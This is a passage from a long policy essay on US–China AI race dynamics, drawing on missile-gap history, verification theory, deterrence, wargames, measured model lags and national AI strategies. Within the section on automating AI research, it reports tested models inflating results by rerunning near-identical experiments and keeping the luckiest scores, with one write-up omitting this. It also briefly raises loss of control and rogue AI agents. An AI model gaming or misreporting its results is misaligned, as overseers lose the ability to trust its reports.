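Five famous cases are not enough to estimate how often arms races stop, but they weaken the claim that great powers never leave one. None of the five races ended because the rivals had come to trust each other. Germany and the United States under Nixon each stopped without an agreement when the government decided it had less to gain from the weapon than from something else. People who expect AI to decide the balance of power would not expect a government to conclude this about AI.

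### The missile gap

A government may also keep racing because it overestimates its rival's commitment. American officials made this mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

The fear began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first ICBM, the R-7, and then used the same rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite. American intelligence agencies issued joint forecasts called National Intelligence Estimates.

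| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs | Period |
|---|---|---|
| **December 1957** | up to 10 prototypes | between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| **August 1958** | 100, then perhaps 500 | 1960, then 1961 or 1962 |
| **February 1960** | 140–200 on launchers | mid-1961 |
| **September 1961** | no more than 25 | at that time |

According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the head of Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have 50 ICBMs by mid-1960, but it had put only four in place.

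The forecasters confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it intended to build. The figures of August 1958 described its technical and industrial capacity. By 1960 the agencies also had some evidence about its intentions. A *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's archive noted that Soviet test firings were continuing "in an orderly fashion" rather than as a crash programme. There had been about 25 by then. Yet the forecast of 140–200 missiles in the *National Intelligence Estimate*, also from the State Department, was still far too high, since even the bottom of its range was more than five times the highest number the agencies thought possible in September 1961.

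The Soviet Union built so few because the R-7 was a poor weapon. Its designer, Sergei Korolev, had begun work before the country had a hydrogen bomb, so he made the rocket large enough to carry a 5.4-ton atomic warhead. That made it very good at launching satellites but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to wait for a better missile. In the meantime he made the empty boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

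American institutions had their own reasons to believe him. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, put its estimate of the Soviet force towards the high end of the range, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the agencies' dispute over the planned size and pace of the Soviet programme to the estimates of late 1959. Those estimates were also the first to emphasise the number of launchers over the number of missiles, because launchers mattered more militarily.

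Better evidence slowly ended the argument over the missile gap. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960 and narrowed the range of plausible missile numbers. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy went through the photographs themselves in January 1961 and found none of the large R-7 launch sites. McNamara said in February that there was no sign of a large Soviet effort. But Dwayne Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that nobody could yet rule out missiles in parts of Siberia that the satellites had not covered. The September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, from the State Department's archive, could draw on the first definite identification of Soviet missile bases.

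By then the United States was ahead, and its lead soon grew. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear falling behind, and by the time of SALT I it had roughly 1,500 ICBM launchers. The American build-up was only one cause of the Soviet one, but American officials eventually faced the large missile force that, ten years earlier, they had wrongly believed already existed.

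Analysts who judge China's or America's plans for AGI from the size of its data centres could repeat the mistake, because size indicates what a country could train but not what it intends to train. This error may also be harder to correct. An R-7 launch site was easy to see in satellite images, but such images can't show whether the chips inside a building are training a frontier model or serving customers.

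### Why some technologies are easier to limit

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and states have still managed to limit warships, missiles and nuclear materials. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that dual use matters because of how it affects the information that states need for an agreement. Two features of a technology are important:

- *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors need to look more closely to catch a cheat.
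- *Integration* is how deeply the technology runs through a country's economy and armed forces. If it is everywhere, a close inspection exposes many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

Arms control is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, or when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, but a state can tolerate either problem alone. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so foreign governments could count battleships without entering a shipyard. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside nuclear plants, but those plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When a technology has both problems, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this the *dead zone*. Volpe puts biotechnology there, which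 helps explain why the Soviet Union could break the biological weapons ban for so long. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and governments and drug companies do not want foreigners examining it.

Political choices can move a technology out of the dead zone or into it. In the 1960s both superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. They later put the missiles in hardened underground silos so they would survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground. This made the missiles easier for the other side to identify, though neither government did it to help arms control.

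In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. Civilian software needs little conversion for military use, so a drone network that monitors crops could do battlefield reconnaissance after small adjustments. AI also removes some of the physical signs of a weapon. A warship without a crew needs no cabins and could look like a cargo vessel. For these reasons, they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

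Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognizable. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware, and refuse to supply countries that did not do the same. This would not end the race, but it would keep rivals' weapons visible and leave open the possibility of limits later. They admit that the cartel could work only if nobody could gain an overwhelming advantage by reaching AGI first, secret leads were short, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. It would therefore be least likely to work if reaching AGI first did give such an advantage, which is what most worries advocates of racing.

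Brundage is more hopeful in the same volume. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, and few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could locate those chips. Each country could then account for how it had used most of its large-scale computing, which would reduce unexplained "dark compute". Brundage thinks this could work for frontier models, but not for the many smaller systems. Vaynman and Volpe reply in effect that AI has no such choke points, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's success despite American chip controls.

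The disagreement is partly about what to limit. Inspectors enforcing a ban on military AI would have to tell military from civilian uses. A cap on the largest training runs avoids this problem because it applies to both, but everyone would also give up the civilian benefits of larger models. Developers could also weaken the cap by finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile after SALT I limited the number of missiles.

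### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

Fearon argues that the first state with AGI probably could not disarm a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, although the case for racing often assumes that it could disarm its rivals. The state would need AGI to make possible either a strike that destroyed all of those weapons or a near-perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse them in realistic conditions. The defender could add decoys, or decide its movements by something like a coin toss, which even a very intelligent system cannot predict without detailed information about the toss. Missile defence is harder still, because a perfect defence would also have to stop bombs that arrived by other means, such as smuggling.

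Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An economic boom caused by AGI would not change this. Fearon therefore sees little reason to panic if a rival gets AGI first, and worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

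If Fearon is right, coming first is worth less than many people think, and in the formal models a smaller prize makes restraint easier. But governments do not always draw that conclusion. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other no matter who struck first, yet they spent years adding more warheads. Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A state that wrongly expected its rival to become invincible might attack the rival's data centres. Mueller advises a government that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable and recommends making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter such attacks.

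Fearon offers no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. Fearon's argument therefore weakens one of the main reasons to race but does not cover loss of control, the main reason to stop.

### What happens when people play out an AI race

The best-documented simulation is *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about competition between states and AI companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. The games predate today's AI systems, but no newer set of games has a comparable record.

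Players usually form four teams: the American and Chinese governments, and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as blockading Taiwan or proposing a treaty, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", roughly equivalent to AGI. When a team deploys it, another roll helps determine whether it is safe.

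Players rarely agreed to slow down or build the final system together. When they did, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The facilitators asked almost every team that was about to deploy whether it wanted to delay for safety's sake, and none did, even though many of the players were interested in AI risk and, in at least ten games, most of them worked in AI development or governance.

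In the simulated races, good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. Some groups paused before anyone reached AGI, which often prevented a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues wonder how realistic such caution is. The researchers also think a good outcome often depends on the two governments first agreeing that neither will use advanced AI to end the other's independence. Without this agreement, the losing side may see the winner's success as a threat to its survival, even if the winner's AI is perfectly safe.

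The rules of the game produce some of these results. The designers gave the teams conditions for victory and made AI advance faster than they themselves expected. They also had companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, which helps explain why governments usually fell behind. Asking players in secret whether they want to cheat may encourage them to do it, and players who break a treaty don't have to live with the consequences. The approaching end of a session may also encourage cheating because, as in a repeated game with a known last round, a team that cheats in the closing minutes has little time to suffer for it. Many of the agreements broke down in those minutes.

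Players tended to portray China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. But most games took place in Britain, the United States and other Western countries, so this is better evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government than of how it actually behaves.

The evidence also consists mainly of recollections. Three facilitators who helped design the game compared their impressions, and they had filled in standard reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so their "often" and "usually" are not measured frequencies. The games can show that informed people find a chain of events plausible, including some that the designers had not worried about enough, such as an attack by the runner-up. But real leaders would have years to decide and their countries at stake, so the games can't show how likely they would be to act the same way.

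Newer exercises focus on one government's decisions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for the government's support.

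The participants disagreed about whether to race. Those who thought falling behind China was more dangerous than AI itself wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. People who expected a large first-mover advantage more seriously considered options that might destabilize relations with China. In the formal models' terms, the participants disagreed about the prize and the shared harm, and the same news led them to opposite policies.

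Predd and colleagues also found that participants wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself, including how plausible China's 12-month schedule was. Officials in 1960 needed the same ability when they tried to estimate how many missiles Khrushchev really had. The exercise could not show whether China would have accepted an offer of restraint, because it had no Chinese team and its premise was that China was racing.

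A third kind of scenario starts with the shared danger. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) covers four sessions about a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. Participants had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response. A serious accident could make governments race harder if each first suspected the other of causing it, rather than persuading them to stop, as people sometimes hope.

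## How long a technical lead lasts, and whether the contest has an end

How much a government can gain by racing depends on how long it can stay ahead. A lead of a few months may bring extra sales and a brief military edge, while a lead that keeps growing could let one country dominate all the others. Leads in AI have been short so far, but if AI takes over AI research, even a short lead might be enough to achieve that dominance.

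### Why the contest may have no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that "race" is the wrong word for America's competition with China, because neither side can finish it. In military AI, each side keeps adding dangerous capabilities, and none of them is the last one needed. New weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries that could build them, and Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread even faster, since digital technology is easy to copy.

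If Arbel and Tokson are right, a country could make its lead permanent only by disabling its rival. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and then watch it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They think that using a superweapon this way would be a catastrophe and could start a nuclear war. Arbel and Tokson add that officials who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

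Arbel and Tokson consider the economic case for racing even weaker. People join a social network because others already use it, which protects the market leader. AI products have few such network effects, and many customers switch to whichever model is cheaper or faster. They conclude that a lead in AI is worth having, like a lead in any other industry, but does not justify abandoning normal regulation.

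In a contest without a finish line, no government can declare victory and stop, and the leader has to keep spending to stay in front. But a short lead is also worth less. Suppose being ahead is worth $5 billion a month to a country, and reaching the next generation of models first costs $40 billion. A year-long lead would be worth buying because it brings in $60 billion, while a four-month lead brings in only $20 billion. A government may still pay for a short lead if it overestimates how long the lead will last, or if it thinks being even a few months behind would be dangerous.

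### How AI methods spread

Companies give away many of their methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Other companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has a commercial reason to give away its Kimi K3 model, because K3 can then run on far more computers than Moonshot can operate itself.

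Rivals can also learn from a model that its maker keeps private. They can use *distillation*, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Observers disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. After Anthropic strengthened its defences in 2026, Chinese companies released only lighter models for about two months, and some took this as proof of dependence. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, regards Moonshot's release of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as a counterexample. Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own design work. One release can't settle the question, because Moonshot might have collected useful answers before the defences were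 strengthened, or found a way around them.

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and spies can steal technology that companies won't sell. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels and say AI companies generally rate two or three. Only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. A state that stole a model's weights would have the model itself, but would still need chips and skilled people to use it.

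A company that keeps its methods secret still gives competitors some information when it sells its product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI explained little about how it had built o1, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and redirected their research towards it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson therefore think that a leader who speeds up may cause its rivals to speed up too.

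### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag in days, counting from the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows the lag on the day each model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Country | Days behind |
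|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | United States | 71 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | China | 130 |
| **Kimi K3** | China | 95 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | China | 64 |
| **Amazon Ergo** | United States | 175 |

A model's lag is smallest at release and grows by one day each day until its maker releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. If a company released a model every 120 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the company's lag would range from 64 to 184 days and average 124.

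Open-weight models are only a rough stand-in for Chinese ones, since Amazon's Ergo is American and Chinese companies keep some of their models private. The research group Epoch AI compares the two countries' models directly, using an index that combines dozens of standard tests. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

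A gap in scores does not convert directly into time. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its index. But Epoch also reports that the best models have improved by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The two estimates can differ because the best models improve in jumps and at an uneven pace. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the countries' top models at 2.7%, but that figure doesn't measure how long China would need to close it.

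The choice of test can affect the measured lead even more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

DeepSeek's quick response to o1 also looks less complete on some tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither R1 nor any later open model had matched o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Developers' own comparisons also need care. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counts 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's launch material for K3. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable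 5 on only 12.

The gap can also narrow and widen again within weeks. Before K3.1 Pro, the best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a different measure from Raschka's. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model scored 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of every other American model. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so the October and December figures may not be fully comparable. But the pattern fits the newsletter Interconnects' view that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

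Public scores also leave out much of what governments care about. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer than the public one. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists ten tests for the Intelligence Index. They cover subjects such as coding, science and office work, and none measures military usefulness. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei has a commercial interest in the American lead. Even so, the gap in one dangerous skill could easily differ from the gap in general ability.

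These measurements support Arbel and Tokson's claim that leads are brief, since almost every estimate is in months. Yet Epoch also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Each model leads only briefly, but American companies have kept the lead by repeatedly releasing better ones.

### Leads that lasted for decades

Some technologies have spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson call extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and stealth aircraft the best counterexamples to their argument. EUV machines use light to print the very fine circuits on advanced chips, and stealth aircraft are hard for radar to detect. In both fields, the leaders have stayed ahead for decades.

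Their advantages rest on factories, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by making things and can't easily write down. A rival with a stolen blueprint would still have to learn how to build the machine. By contrast, a rival can learn an AI method from a research paper or by hiring someone who knows it.

But AI also depends on hardware, so a country might keep a lasting advantage in chips even while its algorithms leak. Arbel and Tokson think that, before o1, much of the American lead rested on chips, data and money. Reasoning models moved part of the contest to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate with less computing power. They accept that chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity may still offer the best route to a lasting lead. How lasting it is depends on how far clever methods can make up for scarce chips.

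Popular products may bring another advantage that is hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback. A rival that downloads or steals a model does not get the customers who provide that feedback.

### Could self-improving AI provide an end?

The most serious challenge to the argument that the race has no finish line is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from the AI testing organization METR, cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

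If automating AI research speeds up progress, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. Suppose two countries are four months apart, and automating AI research makes each country's progress ten times as fast. In the four months before its rival automates, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. Once the rival automates, it is still four months behind, but that lag now represents ten times as much progress.

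Whether a technical lead grows or shrinks depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the leader needs eight months to double its AI's research ability, and its rival starts the same process four months later. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the leader completes its fourth doubling after 15 months. The rival has completed only one by then, and the gap is growing quickly. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, the four-month lag equals half a doubling at first, then a third, then less than a quarter, so the rival gradually catches up.

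If progress accelerates as in the first case, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. The contest would then end, and a country four months behind could lose for good. A government that expected this would have a very strong reason to race and little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down.

Arbel and Tokson expect the second case, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and AI has shown them so far. Developers have had to multiply their computing power to get each further step in performance. Arbel and Tokson think that hardware, factories and electricity would eventually limit a self-improving system too, and that rivals would catch up once their own AI began improving itself.

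That last point holds only if returns diminish. In the accelerating example, the rival enters the same cycle four months late and falls further behind. Chinese companies intend to enter this cycle. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

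Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would let a country overpower everyone below it, an objection that could hold even if AI does improve itself rapidly. For example, AI at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories have to build. And a rival that saw itself falling behind could steal the leading model or attack the project developing it.

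A country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI. The faster AI improves itself, the less time its makers have to check it, and the more likely they are to lose control. Runaway self-improvement might therefore end the race without giving any government that advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard these arguments as conclusive. AI might make companies much better at stopping theft, for example, and nobody knows how far a threatened government would go. In their payoff table, they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, and the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. A country facing a cautious rival now gets 3 whether it races or not. But if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so in this table a government unsure of its rival would still race, despite doubts about a decisive advantage.

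### How close AI is to doing its own research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method on their own. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to beat a strong existing method. It measured their success against a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

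Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest scores, and Sol's write-up did not mention this. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human technique, still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating its own research but that progress has been "exceptionally fast".

Models do better when the goal is to improve a known result. The company Prime Intellect asked them to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model from a starting point of 3,290. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and China's Kimi K3 closed 52%. None of the models tested found a fundamentally new method, but if these scores are any guide, China might not be far behind in automating this kind of research.

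AI companies already use models for much of the work around research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one OpenAI model carrying out the later stages of another's training after a fairly vague instruction. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but warned that one might do so sooner than most institutions expect. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

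The models that Epoch tested could not supply the new ideas that full self-improvement would need, but this result is weak evidence of what their successors will do. One experiment with one human technique also can't show whether returns would accelerate or diminish after automation. A government might not know which was happening until its rival was already pulling ahead.

RAND has advised the United States to prepare for several possibilities. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, as summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), calls for spending now on ways to monitor frontier AI at home and abroad and to verify possible agreements. Those tools would be useful for racing, but they would also make it easier to stop racing.

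### Endurance as well as speed

The first country to reach advanced AI may not benefit most from it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson borrows a distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to use it. During the marathon, countries gain benefits year after year but also suffer accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson expects such incidents to become a normal part of life, so success depends on *net benefit*, the benefits minus the damage.

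In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up gets the technology later but has costs 5% lower than the winner's, which can be enough to overtake the winner. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. The winner's annual costs are 90, leaving it with 10, while the runner-up's are 85.5, leaving it with 14.5. If the winner has a two-year head start, it is 20 ahead when the runner-up begins, and the runner-up catches up about four and a half years later. If the head start is four months, catching up takes about nine months.

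Careful management of AI risks is a large competitive advantage only if accidents do a lot of damage. If the winner's costs are only 10 a year, the same 5% advantage saves the runner-up just 0.5 a year, and the runner-up would need 360 years to make up a two-year head start. If the winner's costs are 102 a year, the winner loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1.

Jackson also assumes that both countries eventually get similar benefits and that their costs stay constant. A winner could learn from its accidents, or use its head start to keep the technology from others. Damage might spread across borders and harm the careful country too. If the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could stop the runner-up from competing.

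Where leads remain short, though, Jackson's argument gives a government a selfish reason to be careful. The government could let a rival finish the sprint first, learn from the rival's mistakes and still come out ahead. The competition would continue, but governments would have less reason to cut safety to gain a few months.

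## What governments say they are pursuing

Jackson's advice suits a government that wants to benefit from AI for decades, but not one that wants above all to build it first. National strategies can help show which goal a government has, but officials also write them to attract investors and impress foreigners, and they are easy to publish. A strategy is better evidence of commitment when it includes a numerical target or a deadline that the government would be embarrassed to miss.

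### Goals, dates and rivals

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares AI to the space race and argues that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan gives many tasks to named agencies. For example, the Commerce Department should develop export controls on parts of chipmaking machines that existing rules don't cover. Other tasks only ask officials to "explore" or "consider" an idea. The plan contains few numbers, one of which is that agencies should hold meetings about AI testing at least twice a year.

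China's central government has published three main texts. The oldest is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The State Council turned to adoption in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, which covers uses from farm drones to companionship for the elderly.

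The third text is the current five-year plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026. In DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The tone is also more confident. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes researcher Meicen Sun recalling that, five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

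Smaller powers also publish ambitious plans. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) proposed greatly expanding public computing capacity. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and aims to be among the world leaders in AI by 2031.

| Strategy | Goal | Date or number | Who answers for it | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 2025** | "global dominance" in AI | none for the goal | many agencies | China |
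| **China, 2017** | the world's main centre of AI innovation | 2030, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan | an office in the science ministry | none |
| **China, AI Plus, 2025** | AI throughout the economy and society | use above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | the state planning commission | none |
| **China, 2026–2030** | self-reliance in technology and wide use of AI | 2030, with no headline figure for AI | the Communist Party leadership | none in the AI chapters |
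| **Britain, 2025** | to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" | public AI computing at least 20 times larger by 2030 | the technology ministry | none, but it warns of falling behind the United States and China |

The Chinese leadership names no rival in its *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, but it may have one in mind. In EUCLERA's English translation, it complains of "hegemony and power politics" and wants to gain the initiative in "fierce international competition". Chinese officials commonly use such phrases about the United States.

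### Do Washington and Beijing want the same thing?

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl criticizes the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Kahl and Mitre distinguish several races, including using AI in national security organizations, spreading it through the economy, and shaping which technology the rest of the world builds on. In their view, Beijing cares much more about some of these races than about AGI. The Wire China reports that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt it is imminent.

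The best documentary evidence for this view is the AI Plus policy, which gives detailed instructions to every ministry and province but does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, adds that the government's 2026 work report also omits AGI. The five-year plan does mention it, so Costigan concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth exploring but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

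Other observers think China is already pursuing AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued in 2025 that China was seeking AGI partly through methods other than ever-larger language models, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

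Chinese documents partly support these observers' view. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for attention to the development of general AI. The five-year plan encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", and its list of scientific projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". It also calls for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, which would be useful for training frontier models but also for serving many users. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post acknowledges that AI Plus stops short of pursuing AGI, but argues that its emphasis on the underlying models suggests wider ambitions.

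Part of the disagreement is about how to translate 通用人工智能, the term used in China's five-year plan. Costigan translates it as "general-purpose" AI, meaning a tool with many uses, while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the same forum, reads it as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chinese speakers also use the term for AGI in the American sense, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone what the planners meant.

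The context suggests a modest commitment. General AI appears in half a sentence, after AI agents, robots and several other technologies. For chips and basic software, by contrast, the planners promise "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs". The plan gives no date for general AI and no measure of progress towards it.

But a modest plan does not limit what China will do. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, points out in the forum that China added far more solar power than its previous five-year plan called for. It added 55 gigawatts in 2021 and 315 in 2025. If AGI came to look achievable or profitable, China might likewise do much more than its plan calls for.

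The contrast between the two countries also depends on who is compared with whom. Chan, for example, mainly compares American labs with Chinese policymakers. The two governments' plans are more alike. The White House doesn't mention AGI in its plan either, and it identifies slow adoption, especially in large organizations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. Chorzempa finds that both governments want to speed up AI's development and spread, and that both support open models despite the risks. Chorzempa thinks they differ most on the role of the state, since Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles while Beijing wants to organize the supply of chips, computing power and data.

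Governments still differ in what they want to be first at. The White House says America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and wants intelligence agencies to track foreign frontier projects. China's planners hope for "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology, a goal they could meet even if a rival were equally good.

The American plan fits part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition of racing, since it calls for lighter rules at home and tighter export controls against rivals. The Chinese plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, which could slow Chinese developers. Neither government says in its plan that its main purpose is to reach AGI first, so neither plan meets the whole definition.

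Even if the two governments have different goals, they will not necessarily find it easier to slow down. Rapley (2026) suggests in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Beijing may see runaway AI as America's problem to solve. A government that doesn't think it is in the dangerous race has little reason to offer concessions to end it.

### Alibaba's road to superintelligence

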